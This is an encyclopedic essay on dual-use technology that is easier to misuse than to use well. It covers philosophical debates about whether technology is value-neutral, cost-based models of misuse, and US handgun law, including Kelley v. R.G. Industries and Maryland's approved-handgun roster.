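# Dual-use technology that is easier to misuse than to use well

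## What it means for a tool to be easier to misuse than to use well

Dual-use technology can be used for both good and harmful ends. A country with nuclear reactors has a source of electricity and part of what it would need for a bomb. A small commercial drone can survey a field or drop a grenade. Governments have controlled such technology for decades, mainly through export licences and arms-control treaties. The usual worry is that somebody will, with some effort, adapt a useful tool to a harmful purpose.

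A tool has *asymmetric ease of misuse* when its design makes harmful use require less skill, money, time or risk than beneficial use. How often people misuse the tool and how badly anyone gets hurt are separate questions. Arguments about banning or redesigning a product often go wrong by confusing the ease of misuse with its frequency or severity, or by confusing those two with each other.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

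The older meaning of "dual-use" comes from arms control. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export law still uses this meaning. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the European Union's rules, defines a dual-use item as one with both civil and military uses, and the items that need a licence range from nuclear materials to lasers and marine equipment.

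The newer meaning of "dual use" contrasts good uses with harmful ones. It took hold in the life sciences after 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus that was 100 per cent lethal. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) describes a dilemma in which the same technologies can serve "human betterment" or bioterrorism. The World Health Organization still makes this distinction in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), which refers to research with both beneficial and harmful purposes.

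The mousepox case also shows that the two meanings don't always apply to the same technology. *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) points out that a virus that lethal has obvious malign uses but no obvious military ones. No army can control such a virus once it is released, which makes it a poor weapon of war, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. Conversely, a drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress has a military use that is benign.

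In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter attribute the split between the older and newer meanings of "dual use" to differences in access. States had a monopoly on nuclear technology, so the distinction between civil and military programmes mattered most. Biological tools were far more accessible, and the fear was of terrorists and accidents. The newer meaning is the useful one for judging whether a tool is easier to misuse than to use well. One of the narrower definitions, which Riebe and colleagues quote from Forge, covers only things that might become part of a weapon, including an improvised one, so it leaves out technologies that cause harm in other ways.

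### Misuse and affordance

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines *misuse* as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and the definition also applies to other tools. It excludes accidents and incompetence, so a cook who accidentally cuts a finger has not misused the knife.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell concede that misuse is a contentious and political concept, so they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would call harmful. Righetti and Boulanin describe Ukrainian soldiers modifying commercial drones to fight an invading army and Islamic State using commercial drones in terrorist attacks, and they add that military use is not automatically misuse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives a harder case, in which a flood-mapping system later supports border surveillance. People will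 disagree about whether that is misuse, and no definition will settle the disagreement.

*Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language technology, narrows the idea further to the malicious reuse of things made without harmful intent. This excludes tools whose main use is harmful. The definition suits researchers who want to know what others might do with their work, but it suits regulators less well because people often disagree about whether a tool's main use is harmful.

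What people can do with a tool, good or bad, depends on its *affordances*. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the noun for what surroundings offer an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance holds between an object and a particular user. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but may not to a small child. An affordance doesn't depend on what the user wants, so a postbox affords posting a letter even when nobody has one to post. The designer Don Norman brought the term into design. His *Affordances and Design* adds that designers care mainly about the affordances users notice, while some real ones are dangerous and some are still undiscovered.

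A product's affordances are the actions that its design makes possible or easy for a given user. So a product can be hard for most buyers to misuse but easy for the few who have a particular skill. A harmful affordance can also go unnoticed for years until somebody posts a video of it.

### Four quantities

*Ease* is how little effort, expense and risk a use involves for the person attempting it, including the risk of injury or arrest. Righetti and Boulanin call work "misuse-ready" when it needs little further engineering to cause harm, so a mature software package is more misuse-ready than a theoretical paper on the same subject. *Frequency* is how often each kind of use happens. It rises with ease and with the number of people who want to do the thing, which is small for serious violence. *Severity* is how much harm one misuse does, to be weighed against the good that one proper use does.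 The comparison also depends on what both honest users and criminals would do without the tool.

Frequency and severity together give *net harm*, the total harm from all misuses minus the total benefit from all uses. If people misuse a tool *m* times a year with an average harm of *h*, and use it well *u* times with an average benefit of *b*, then

net harm = *m* × *h* − *u* × *b*

Ease does not appear in the expression. It matters only through its effect on *m* and *u*. (Anderljung and Hazell break value down in the same way, on the way to a formula for weighing misuse against use.)

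Gibson used a knife to illustrate that the same edge affords cutting and being cut. Judged by skill alone, a kitchen knife is arguably easier to misuse than to use well, because stabbing someone takes no training and boning a chicken takes some. Knives still do far more good than harm, because nearly everybody who picks one up wants to prepare food. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million households in a city each use a kitchen knife twice a day, or 730 million times a year in total, and that ten people a year die in attacks with kitchen knives. That is one killing for every 73 million uses. If a regulator counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the good uses outweigh the killings as long as each use is worth more than about 14 cents. Counting non-fatal injuries would raise that figure somewhat.

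Nuclear technology, by contrast, is hard to misuse. Only a few well-resourced and determined actors, mostly states, can produce a nuclear weapon, whereas Righetti and Boulanin think any motivated person could assemble a crude mobile weapon from open-source designs and shop-bought parts. Misuse is also rare, and Harris, Acton and Lin note in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that 1945 is the only time anyone has used atomic weapons. Enriched uranium is still restricted because a single successful misuse could destroy a city.

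In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas uses an invented case to show how a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh a likely benefit. A scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could become able to spread between people through the air. The knowledge has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. The chance of an attack would have to fall to 2.5 per cent for the expected gain to equal the expected loss.

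Real harms differ in size by factors of thousands, but coarse scoring methods hide this. The sample risk matrix that Righetti and Boulanin reproduce multiplies a likelihood score from one to three by a severity score from one to three, so a rare catastrophe and an everyday nuisance both score three.

Numbers like Douglas's are hard to find for actual technologies, and the answer depends heavily on them. But the arithmetic shows why being very hard to misuse is a weak defence of a tool when the worst case is bad enough. It also shows why a child's ability to misuse a kitchen knife is a weak argument against it.

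### Substitution

Douglas simplifies the scientist's choice by stipulating that nobody else will make the discovery. Without that assumption, refusing is also a gamble, because another team may publish the same result. If there is an 80 per cent chance of that, refusing saves an expected 500 lives instead of 2,500.

The same reasoning applies to products, where switching to another tool when someone restricts or redesigns the first is called *substitution*. An attacker without a kitchen knife may use a screwdriver instead, in which case removing the knife prevents only the additional harm it would have done. Honest users also substitute, and a restriction does them little harm if they have a good replacement. The worst case for a regulator is a tool that attackers can easily replace but honest users cannot.

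### How a design makes misuse the easier use

Whatever one makes of the claim that tools are neutral and only their users are open to judgement, designs plainly differ in how far they smooth the way to harm. A design can do it in several ways:

- It removes the need for skill, as image generators did for realistic fake photographs, which used to take slow work in an editing program.
- It lowers the cost: in 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words of machine-written text, cheap enough for a fraudster to write to each victim individually.
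- It hides the user, which in cyberattacks and biological attacks, according to Harris and colleagues, makes deterrence and reprisal much less effective.
- It reaches many victims at once, like the automated phishing system that researchers built in 2018, which sent tailored messages far faster than a human operator could.
- Its safeguards come off easily, as in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where disabling the safety filter took trivial effort.

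Most of these features also help honest users, which official definitions of dangerous technology tend to leave out. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) bases its definition on that wording. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) extends the term "weaponization" to systems that materially reduce the skill, time or resources needed to carry out harm, but not to a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets.

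Both tests are absolute, in that they measure how easy harm becomes and ignore the effect on good uses. Asymmetric ease is comparative. Easier word processing helps blackmailers, but it helps everyone else at least as much, so it does not tilt towards misuse. A design tilts towards misuse when the good use requires further work that the design does not reduce. Software security is a fairly clear case. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that generating candidate attacks often takes less work than validating every patch, and that finding one weak component differs from securing a whole varied system. A tool that speeds up the search for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders still have to patch the flaws they find.

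An absolute test still makes sense where a single misuse could be catastrophic. If a product put nuclear weapons within reach of amateurs, the fact that it also made reactors cheaper would not make up for the danger.

### Restricting the tool or punishing the misuse

A government that wants to reduce misuse can act before or after it happens. *Capability restriction* limits in advance which tools exist, who may have them or what they can do. Punishment penalizes the person who did harm with a tool, without restricting the tool itself.

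Anderljung and Hazell observe that societies mostly wait for misuse to happen and then punish it, with good reason. The police can find out afterward what someone did and why, but a supplier usually can't know this beforehand. Their example is a question to a chatbot about the most effective ways to hack a certain network, which a criminal and a security professional looking for weak points could ask in identical words. A restriction strict enough to stop the criminal would also stop the professional.

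Punishment only works, though, if somebody can identify the offender, which is harder when a tool's design hides its user. The offender also has to fear the penalty, and the harm has to be something a society can bear before it punishes anyone. Chemical weapons don't meet that last condition, so the treaty that bans them also leads governments to restrict many of the precursors.

A tool can be restricted without being taken away. Makers of commercial drones build in geofences, virtual boundaries at which the drone warns its operator and hovers in place. A kitchen knife with a rounded tip would chop onions about as well as a pointed one but would be much worse for stabbing. Switching to rounded knives might not save many lives, though, because pointed knives last for decades and nearly every kitchen already has one.

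## Can a tool itself favour harm?

The *value-neutrality thesis* is the claim that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves and that only their users can be judged morally. Many people know it from the American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Heyndels (2023) collects less partisan versions in *Technology and Neutrality*. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry writes that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. If the thesis is true, it is at least odd to say that a design favours misuse, since any such tendency would be the user's.

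### Pitt's defence

Philosophers of technology mostly reject the neutrality thesis, and engineers often take it for granted, so few people have argued for it at length. Joseph Pitt is the main exception, with "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) rejects his argument but calls it the best defence of the thesis.

Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves them to act. A pistol cannot endorse anything. If it nevertheless contained a value, Pitt argues, people should be able to find that value by examining the pistol, and Pitt thinks nobody can. Pitt applies the same test to the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses made them low to stop buses, and therefore the black New Yorkers who relied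 on buses, from reaching the beaches, though other scholars dispute this history. Pitt responds that the drawings give a bridge's clearance as a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and that nothing in them marks one number as racist and the other as ordinary engineering.

If someone claims to see a value in an object, Pitt asks whose value it is. Virginia Tech's football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players. An object's effects don't establish its values either, because black New Yorkers could still have reached the beach if bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses. If the claim is only that engineers weigh things like safety against cost, Pitt accepts it but considers it trivial, since all human decisions involve values in that way. Pitt also worries that people who blame machines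 are trying to escape responsibility for their own choices.

Horrible examples don't easily refute the view that technology is value-neutral. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, rejects this view but explains how a defender could account for even the Nazi gas chambers. The defender could argue that their effects depended on what Hitler and his subordinates wanted, and that nobody would have built them without those wishes.

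Heyndels's analysis narrows down what is in dispute. The neutrality thesis concerns artefacts, meaning things like hammers and bridges that people make on purpose to do something. It is much harder to defend for whole systems that include the people who run them. Pitt says that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample would refute the thesis. A critic can therefore accept that hammers are neutral while denying that a city bench with spikes to keep homeless people off it is. A weaker thesis would be that artefacts embody opposing values that always cancel out, but Heyndels doubts that adding up values this way makes sense. Rejecting the thesis does not mean holding objects responsible. In Heyndels's view, responsibility stays with human beings, including those who made the object.

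Heyndels rejects the thesis because Pitt treats artefacts as bare physical objects. A hammer can be a bad hammer, but a purely physical description cannot express that. Describing it as a hammer requires saying what it is for, and historians and sociologists regularly find out what things are for. If the evidence shows that designers intended a harmful function and that most users put the thing to that use, the claim that it embodies a bad value is not mysterious. This argument works well for gas chambers and sea dikes, where purpose and use coincide, but it helps less with a tool that most people use well and a few use badly.

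### Inventions as changes in cost

Morrow is less interested in what an object contains than in what happens once somebody has invented it. In Morrow's formulation, the thesis is that an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences relevant to its use, or if people with "minimally decent" preferences use it in ignorance. (A matching clause covers good consequences.)

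A preference is vicious if merely having it deserves condemnation, like wanting to harm an innocent person. All other preferences are minimally decent. This standard is deliberately low, so ordinary failings such as not sticking to a diet count as decent. A preference is relevant if it affects whether or how someone uses the invention. Wanting to stay dry is relevant to umbrellas, for example, but preferring pizza to pastries usually isn't. The clause about ignorance covers cases like thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects, whose inventors and users may well have meant no harm.

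The argument for the thesis in this form starts from the premise that an invention affects the world only through people's use of it, or their reactions to its possible use. If the effect is bad, the user either knew it would be, and so wanted something bad, or was ignorant. On this argument, the fault lies with the user in both cases.

To refute this, Morrow needs a case with bad results, no vicious wishes and no ignorance, and gets one from microeconomics. An invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes money, time, nausea, embarrassment and anything else people would rather avoid. Morrow's example is Iris, a lover of musicals who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show costs Iris six hours of travel, and the local community theatre costs almost none. If *B* is the value of the Broadway show to Iris, *L* the value of the local one and *c* the cost of an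 hour's travel, Iris goes to Broadway only if

*B* − 6*c* > *L*

A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way, and the condition becomes *B* − 2*c* > *L*. If *B* is 10, *L* is 6 and *c* is 1, Iris chooses the local theatre before the train (4 against 6) and Broadway after it (8 against 6). The train changes the choice by making Broadway easier to reach relative to the local theatre, without changing Iris's tastes or forcing anyone to do anything.

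The same mechanism can make everybody worse off. A fleet with traditional gear can hardly overfish a large fishery, but a fleet with industrial gear easily can. All the skippers would do better in the long run if each limited the catch. But a skipper who holds back while the others carry on gives up this year's fish without saving the stock, because the others run it down anyway. So they all fish hard and can all end up poorer than before they had the new gear, even though no skipper wants the fish gone and every skipper may understand what is happening. Morrow finds the same structure in the nuclear arms race, in which any one country could gain power by building an arsenal, but the chance of collective annihilation rose as more countries did so.

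Morrow's other counterexample involves only one person. People often give too much weight to immediate rewards. Television entertains immediately, whereas learning an instrument can be frustrating and its rewards come much later, so the invention of television could lead people to swap a better use of their evenings for a worse one. Cheap junk food has a similar effect on people who discount their future health.

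A defender of neutrality might reply that these preferences are vices, because the skipper is selfish and the viewer is lazy. Morrow answers that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing, and that impatience is only a minor fault. Even if these preferences are vices, nearly everyone has them, and the neutrality thesis then amounts only to the claim that technology would do no harm in a world of saints. Morrow compares this to saying that the problem with a toxic insecticide is that humans are susceptible to it.

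The fishing case is the more convincing of the two, because many viewers would dispute the large claim that television made them worse off on balance. But the fishing case refutes the thesis only as Morrow formulates it. Pitt could accept everything said about the fleet and still question whether the net itself contains any value.

### When a wrong gets cheaper

Overfishing and watching television aren't misuse, since nobody intends any harm. Morrow's paper also contains a brief extension of the model that bears much more directly on misuse. Many people have some bad wishes and some reluctance to act on them. Morrow represents the reluctance as a penalty, which the person's conscience subtracts from whatever they would gain by behaving badly. In symbols, a person does wrong only if

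*g* − *c* − *p* > *e*

where *g* is the gain from the wrong, *c* is its cost in money, effort and risk, *p* is the penalty of conscience and *e* is what the person would get by behaving well.

In an example with invented numbers, a thousand employees would each gain 10 from a day off with a forged doctor's note. Forging one takes 7 in trouble and risk, *e* is zero, and the penalties of conscience are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The 300 people with a penalty below 3 forge notes. Then a free website starts producing convincing notes, and the trouble and risk fall to 3. Now the 700 people with a penalty below 7 forge notes. The 400 newcomers have the same wishes and scruples as before, but the trouble and risk of forging a note had deterred them.

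A lower *c* raises the number of misuses more when more people are close to the threshold. A great many people may be close to it for forging banknotes, but very few are for mass murder.

The model also shows why it matters whether a design helps honest and dishonest users equally. If the employer made it easier to get a day off honestly, raising *e* from 0 to 4, the number of forgers would drop back to 300 even with the website running.

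A tool can also weaken its user's reluctance to do harm. Tollon (2021) observes in *Artifacts and affordances* that weapons which kill from a distance get around both soldiers' fear of being killed and their resistance to killing. In Morrow's terms, the fear is part of *c* and the resistance is part of *p*, so a remotely operated drone lowers both.

It is harder to establish whether carrying a weapon changes what a person wants. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reports that carrying an M-16 rifle through about three years of military service felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. Miller contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and knew that carrying it would sooner or later lead him to fire it. Morrow's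 basic model doesn't depend on the answer, because it explains changes in behaviour while holding preferences constant.

### Looking for the value in the object

Miller answers Pitt more directly, arguing that an object's material properties can embed a value in it. An object passes Miller's test if it has a function that serves some value, good or bad, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps pass this test, with a design that an ordinary crematorium has no use for. According to the philosopher Eric Katz, they had extra chambers to speed up the work and let the ashes of different bodies mix, because there would be no burials.

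Miller also argues that values in objects are not trivial, because objects last. If Winner's story is true, Moses's bridges kept buses out long after racial segregation had stopped being respectable. Designers could once have made the New York subway accessible to disabled people at a feasible cost, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. Pitt says that machines don't make anyone do anything, but Miller replies that the bridges make bus passengers do something other than go to the beach.

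Heyndels thinks that some of Miller's arguments do not refute Pitt, who can always reply that the matter itself does not favour any use. A bigger problem for dual-use tools is that hardly any of them pass Miller's test. The edge of a kitchen knife has an excellent justification other than stabbing. The case for the pointed tip is less clear, but cooks use it for some jobs.

Michael Klenk objects to a related view, on which an object embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and the design is capable of doing so. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who hold this view, say that a sea dike embodies safety because safety is what it is for, whereas a kitchen knife does not embody health even if it helps somebody eat well. As Tollon presents Klenk's objection, nobody can go back and change what a designer intended, so the object's value could never change either, however people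 came to use it. Intentions are also hard to discover. Two engineers could make physically identical objects for different ends, and it would be unclear whose intentions counted. (Heyndels deals with part of this by including the purposes of later users, so that an object made for a good end can come to embody a bad value if most people use it badly.)

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, the actions an object enables or encourages. On this view, an object embodies a value if it affords valuable actions, whatever its designer intended. Presumably it can also embody a bad value by encouraging harmful actions. Although affordances depend on users, Klenk considers them objective, much as a red thing is still red when nobody is looking at it.

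Tollon adds that affordances differ in strength. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but on Tollon's account the AK-47 invites it more strongly because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, while a handgun is arguably for self-defence. Grading affordances is useful because it allows for tools that favour harm to different degrees. The example is weaker because it relies on the designers' intentions, which Klenk wanted to leave out. It is also little help in judging which gun does more harm in practice, since that depends on such things as price and how many people carry one.

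In *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for the conference OEB Global, Luciano Floridi also grades tools by how strongly they favour good or evil. He compares technology to a ball, which can be at rest because no force acts on it or because equal forces push it in opposite directions. Floridi argues that technology is never at rest in the first way, because people always design it for some uses rather than others. It is "double-charged", with one force towards good and another towards evil, usually of unequal strength. A coffee maker can burn someone's fingers, but its force towards good is far stronger. A child's blunt butter knife can hardly kill anyone, whereas a bayonet can kill but is poor for spreading butter.

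Floridi distinguishes this from dual use, which is a fact about what people can do with a technology. A supporter of nuclear weapons might agree that nuclear power has both civilian and military uses and consider it more good than evil in both. The distinction is sound, but Floridi gives no way of measuring the forces, and people who disagree about handguns will disagree about which force is stronger. Floridi judges digital technologies to be mostly a force for good "when properly designed", a condition that excludes many of the cases that worry regulators.

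### Blaming users and regulating tools

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that design affects how much harm people do. Tollon remarks that nobody would claim that a gun contributes nothing to a killing. Even on the NRA's view, as the sociologist Bruno Latour describes it, the gun speeds up the act. So a defender of neutrality can consistently say that a design raises the rate of killing and that each killing is entirely the killer's fault. For example, the 400 new forgers are fully to blame for their forged notes, even though there would be 400 fewer forgers without the website.

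A regulator who wants fewer forgeries only needs to know how many there are. Safety standards already work this way. One of Floridi's examples is the microwave oven that stops when somebody opens the door, and a regulator can sensibly require that without first deciding whether microwaves are good or evil. Somebody who thinks guns embody evil could still oppose a particular ban, arguing that criminals would switch to something worse.

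The philosophical dispute matters more for deciding whether designers are to blame. Pitt fears that rejecting neutrality excuses users, and Miller replies that makers escape blame if we accept it. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed at Nuremberg to have dealt only with technical matters, and later admitted that he had exploited technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. But blaming the maker need not reduce the user's blame. A killer can be wholly to blame for a murder while the manufacturer is also to blame for selling a weapon that it knew would mostly attract murderers.

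Miller thinks the dispute also matters because it affects how engineers should decide whether to refuse work. If a death camp is neutral, they have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones before refusing to build it. If it embodies evil, they should refuse outright, just as people condemn slavery without first asking what it did for economic growth. This argument is persuasive for death camps but doesn't apply to dual-use tools, whose good uses are real and often common, so regulators have to weigh them whichever side is right about neutrality.

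Whether technology is neutral doesn't settle how it should be regulated. Governments would have reason to lock up enriched uranium even if it were perfectly neutral, though IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that neutrality seems to absolve inventors and to recommend free and open innovation. Morrow warns that rejecting neutrality does not by itself justify controls on inventors. Foreseeing an invention's effects would require knowing what people want, how the invention will change their behaviour far into the future, and how it will interact with technologies that don't exist yet. If society punished inventors for abuses they could not have foreseen, reasonable engineers would stop developing new things.

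Morrow doesn't consider these reasons decisive. They count most against making inventors liable for distant effects, and much less against redesigning a product that has been on sale for years, because by then there are records of how people misuse it. Morrow also suspects that it is easier to predict which of several designs will do best than whether an invention will make the world worse. For example, if an online service with information about political candidates' records takes time and expertise to use, well-funded interest groups will use it and the average voter won't. Making it easy to use would bring in some ordinary voters, so the layout alone can change who benefits from the same information.

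## Cheap handguns and pistols that convert to machine guns

Researchers have found that a gunshot victim's chance of survival depends a good deal on which gun the attacker used. This counts against the NRA's slogan that people, not guns, do the killing, which implies that survival should depend on what the attacker wanted and hardly at all on the gun. It is harder to say whether some handguns are worse than others in a way that justifies banning them. American lawmakers have tried to single out small, cheap handguns known as "Saturday night specials" and, more recently, very popular pistols that are easy, though illegal, to convert into machine guns.

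### How far the gun decides who dies

About one in six victims of criminal shootings in the United States dies. In 1972 the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared fatal and non-fatal shootings and found that the circumstances, attackers and victims were much the same. He concluded that chance often determined whether a victim lived, since a small change in the bullet's path would have killed many of the survivors. Victims shot with larger-calibre guns, which fire wider bullets, were also more likely to die. Zimring called this effect of a gun's power "instrumentality".

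Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the comparison with better data. Boston's police had files on 221 gun homicides and 1,012 non-fatal shootings from 2010 to 2014. Braga and Cook took the homicides and a random sample of 300 survivors, which left 220 deaths and 291 survivors after a few exclusions. The police had established the calibre in 367 of these 511 cases.

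Compared with small calibres (.22 to .32), the odds of death were 2.25 times as high for medium calibres (.38, .380 and 9 mm) and 4.54 times as high for large ones, such as .357 Magnum and .45. The margins of error are wide, from 1.37 to 3.70 for medium calibres and from 2.37 to 8.70 for large ones, but both ranges are above 1, the value that would mean no difference. Odds are deaths divided by survivals, so the death rate doesn't rise by the same multiples. For example, if one in ten victims of small-calibre shootings died, about one in five would die with medium calibres and about one in three with large ones.

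Braga and Cook found no evidence for the obvious objection, that determined killers choose bigger guns. Calibre had no significant relationship with the motive, the victim's age or criminal record, the number of shots, or the number and position of the wounds. Researchers can't assign guns to criminals at random, so this is about as close to an experiment as they can get. Some attackers may still have been more determined in ways that aren't recorded in police files.

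Braga and Cook also estimated that Boston would have had 39.5 per cent fewer gun homicides if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In their raw counts, the odds of death are only about 1.5 times as high for medium calibres and 3 times as high for large ones as for small ones, so the estimate depends on the statistical adjustments. It also covers only one city, and an attacker with a weaker gun might fire more shots.

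Experts disagree about what share of the gun homicides a policy prevents would happen anyway by other means. In a RAND survey that Braga and Cook quote, experts who favoured permissive gun laws typically said 90 per cent, while those who favoured restrictive laws typically said 20 per cent.

A powerful gun makes each assault more dangerous, but its design doesn't necessarily favor misuse, because the same power helps a shopkeeper stop a robber. A handgun favors misuse only if it serves criminals well and everyone else badly, and in 1985 Maryland's highest court decided that such handguns existed.

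### Kelley v. R.G. Industries

Olen Kelley was working in a grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest. The gun was a Rohm .38 revolver, designed in West Germany and assembled in Miami. A price guide of the time listed it at $35 in good condition. Kelley sued under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm even if it took every possible care.

In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc* (1985), the Supreme Court of Maryland first rejected the claim that makers of handguns in general are strictly liable for crimes. Maryland's courts apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities only to people who own or occupy land. Strict liability for defective products didn't apply either, because the judges thought that Kelley had confused a dangerous function with a defect. A revolver that fires a bullet where its user points it is working properly. Similarly, a car is defective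 if its fuel tank sits where an ordinary rear-end collision could make it explode, but not merely because a driver can run down pedestrians with it.

The judges then created a new liability that applied only to Saturday night specials. They described these as light, short-barrelled, easy to hide, cheap, badly made, inaccurate and unreliable, and therefore attractive to criminals but "virtually useless" for policing, sport or protection. Their evidence included Congress's 1968 restrictions on importing such guns and testimony from a lawyer for the Washington police that the guns misfired regularly and were hard to trace. The NRA's executive vice president had told senators that the guns had no sporting purpose. A salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary had reportedly recommended one model to shops near a "ghetto area" and said he would be afraid to fire another.

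The statistics were weaker evidence for the judges' claim that the *chief use* of Saturday night specials was crime. In one federal study, 71 per cent of the handguns that police seized in sixteen cities were short-barrelled and easy to conceal. But the judges needed to know what share of all such guns criminals used. Suppose a city has 100,000 small handguns and its police seize 1,000 crime guns a year, 710 of them small. Then fewer than one in a hundred of the city's small handguns turns up in a crime that year. Many small handguns are also neither cheap nor badly made.

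So the ruling depends mainly on the claim that these guns had almost no good use. NRA-ILA's *Saturday Night Specials* (1999), from the NRA's lobbying arm, disputes this with a federal report that described self-defence handguns as generally small and light. The judges had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a high-quality small handgun did not count as a Saturday night special, and that a trial judge had to find other signs, such as low cost or poor workmanship, before letting a jury consider whether a gun was one. This doesn't answer the objection for buyers who can't afford a good gun and would rather have a bad one than none.

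Under the new rule, an innocent victim of a criminal shooting could sue anyone in the marketing chain, including the shop. To be fair to companies that had no warning, the judges exempted guns sold to the public before the ruling, except in Kelley's own case. Critics worried that juries would sympathise with victims and widen the category to cover most handguns.

### Liability for a whole kind of product

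Kelley's case is an example of *category liability*, an unusual kind of ruling in which a court holds a manufacturer liable for selling a type of product at all. Many American courts judge designs by a *risk-utility* test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. California's courts adopted a version in 1978 that requires the manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once a victim shows that the design caused the injury.

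In practice, the argument is usually about whether the maker could have sold something safer. *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc.* (2002), another ruling of the Supreme Court of Maryland, quotes the standard from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. This test works for a saw without a guard but works badly for a Saturday night special, because a well-made, accurate and less concealable version would be a different gun.

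The Restatement leaves some room for condemning designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", meaning so dangerous and so nearly useless that the victim needn't propose an alternative design. Its example is an exploding cigar. Even this exception is contentious. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, a Cornell law note, argued for removing the caveat that allowed it.

One reason for caution is that imposing this liability may in effect ban the product. Courts had already split over toy slingshots by the time of Kelley's case. Michigan judges held that a manufacturer could be liable for marketing slingshots directly to children, who would foreseeably misuse them. California judges rejected a similar claim, partly because it would have banned the toys by judicial decree. Unlike judges, who see one injured person and one product at a time, legislators can hold hearings and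 look at the whole market.

In *Halliday*, Maryland's judges deferred to the legislature for much the same reason. A three-year-old had shot himself with his father's pistol, and his mother argued that the manufacturer should have included a child-resistant device. The judges refused to apply the risk-utility test because the pistol hadn't malfunctioned. Courts in Florida and New Jersey had allowed claims against Glock over missing safety features, even though the guns worked as intended.

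### Maryland's list of approved handguns

Maryland's legislators argued for two years about the Kelley ruling. In 1986 two bills failed, one to reverse the new liability and another to make selling a Saturday night special a crime. In 1988 the legislature ended strict liability for crimes other people commit with a gun, unless the seller conspired with the criminal. In exchange, it created a Handgun Roster Board and banned making or selling handguns the Board had not approved.

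*Maryland Public Safety Section 5-405* lists nine characteristics that the Board must consider without giving any of them undue weight. The sorting below is approximate because several characteristics matter to both criminals and honest owners.

| Characteristic | What it mainly tracks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Concealability | Misuse | A robber needs to hide a gun, though so do plain-clothes police and people with carry permits |
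| Ballistic accuracy | Legitimate use | Target shooters and police need it more than a robber at close range |
| Weight | Misuse | A light gun is easier to carry unnoticed |
| Quality of materials | Legitimate use | Poor metal makes a gun wear out and can endanger its owner |
| Quality of manufacture | Legitimate use | A regular user needs a gun that keeps working |
| Reliability as to safety | Legitimate use | A gun that fires by accident threatens the owner and bystanders |
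| Calibre | Both | More power makes an assault deadlier and self-defence more effective |
| Detectability by security equipment | Misuse | An honest owner gains little from a gun that airport scanners miss |
| Usefulness for sport, self-protection or policing | Legitimate use | This is the direct test of a good use |

The Board's criteria don't include price or the number of crimes involving a model. It judges a gun mostly from its design, so its test is closer to asymmetric ease of misuse than to net harm. The Board also starts from a presumption against sale. Anyone who petitions to add a handgun to the list has to prove that it belongs there, and the petition counts as denied if the Board doesn't respond within 45 days.

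The judges in *Halliday* thought the legislature had adopted "some form of risk-utility analysis". If so, it had moved the analysis from a jury, which looks at a gun after somebody has used it in a crime, to a board that looks at it before anyone can buy it. That spares manufacturers unpredictable damages and gives them a clear answer, but a mistaken refusal affects every potential buyer in the state.

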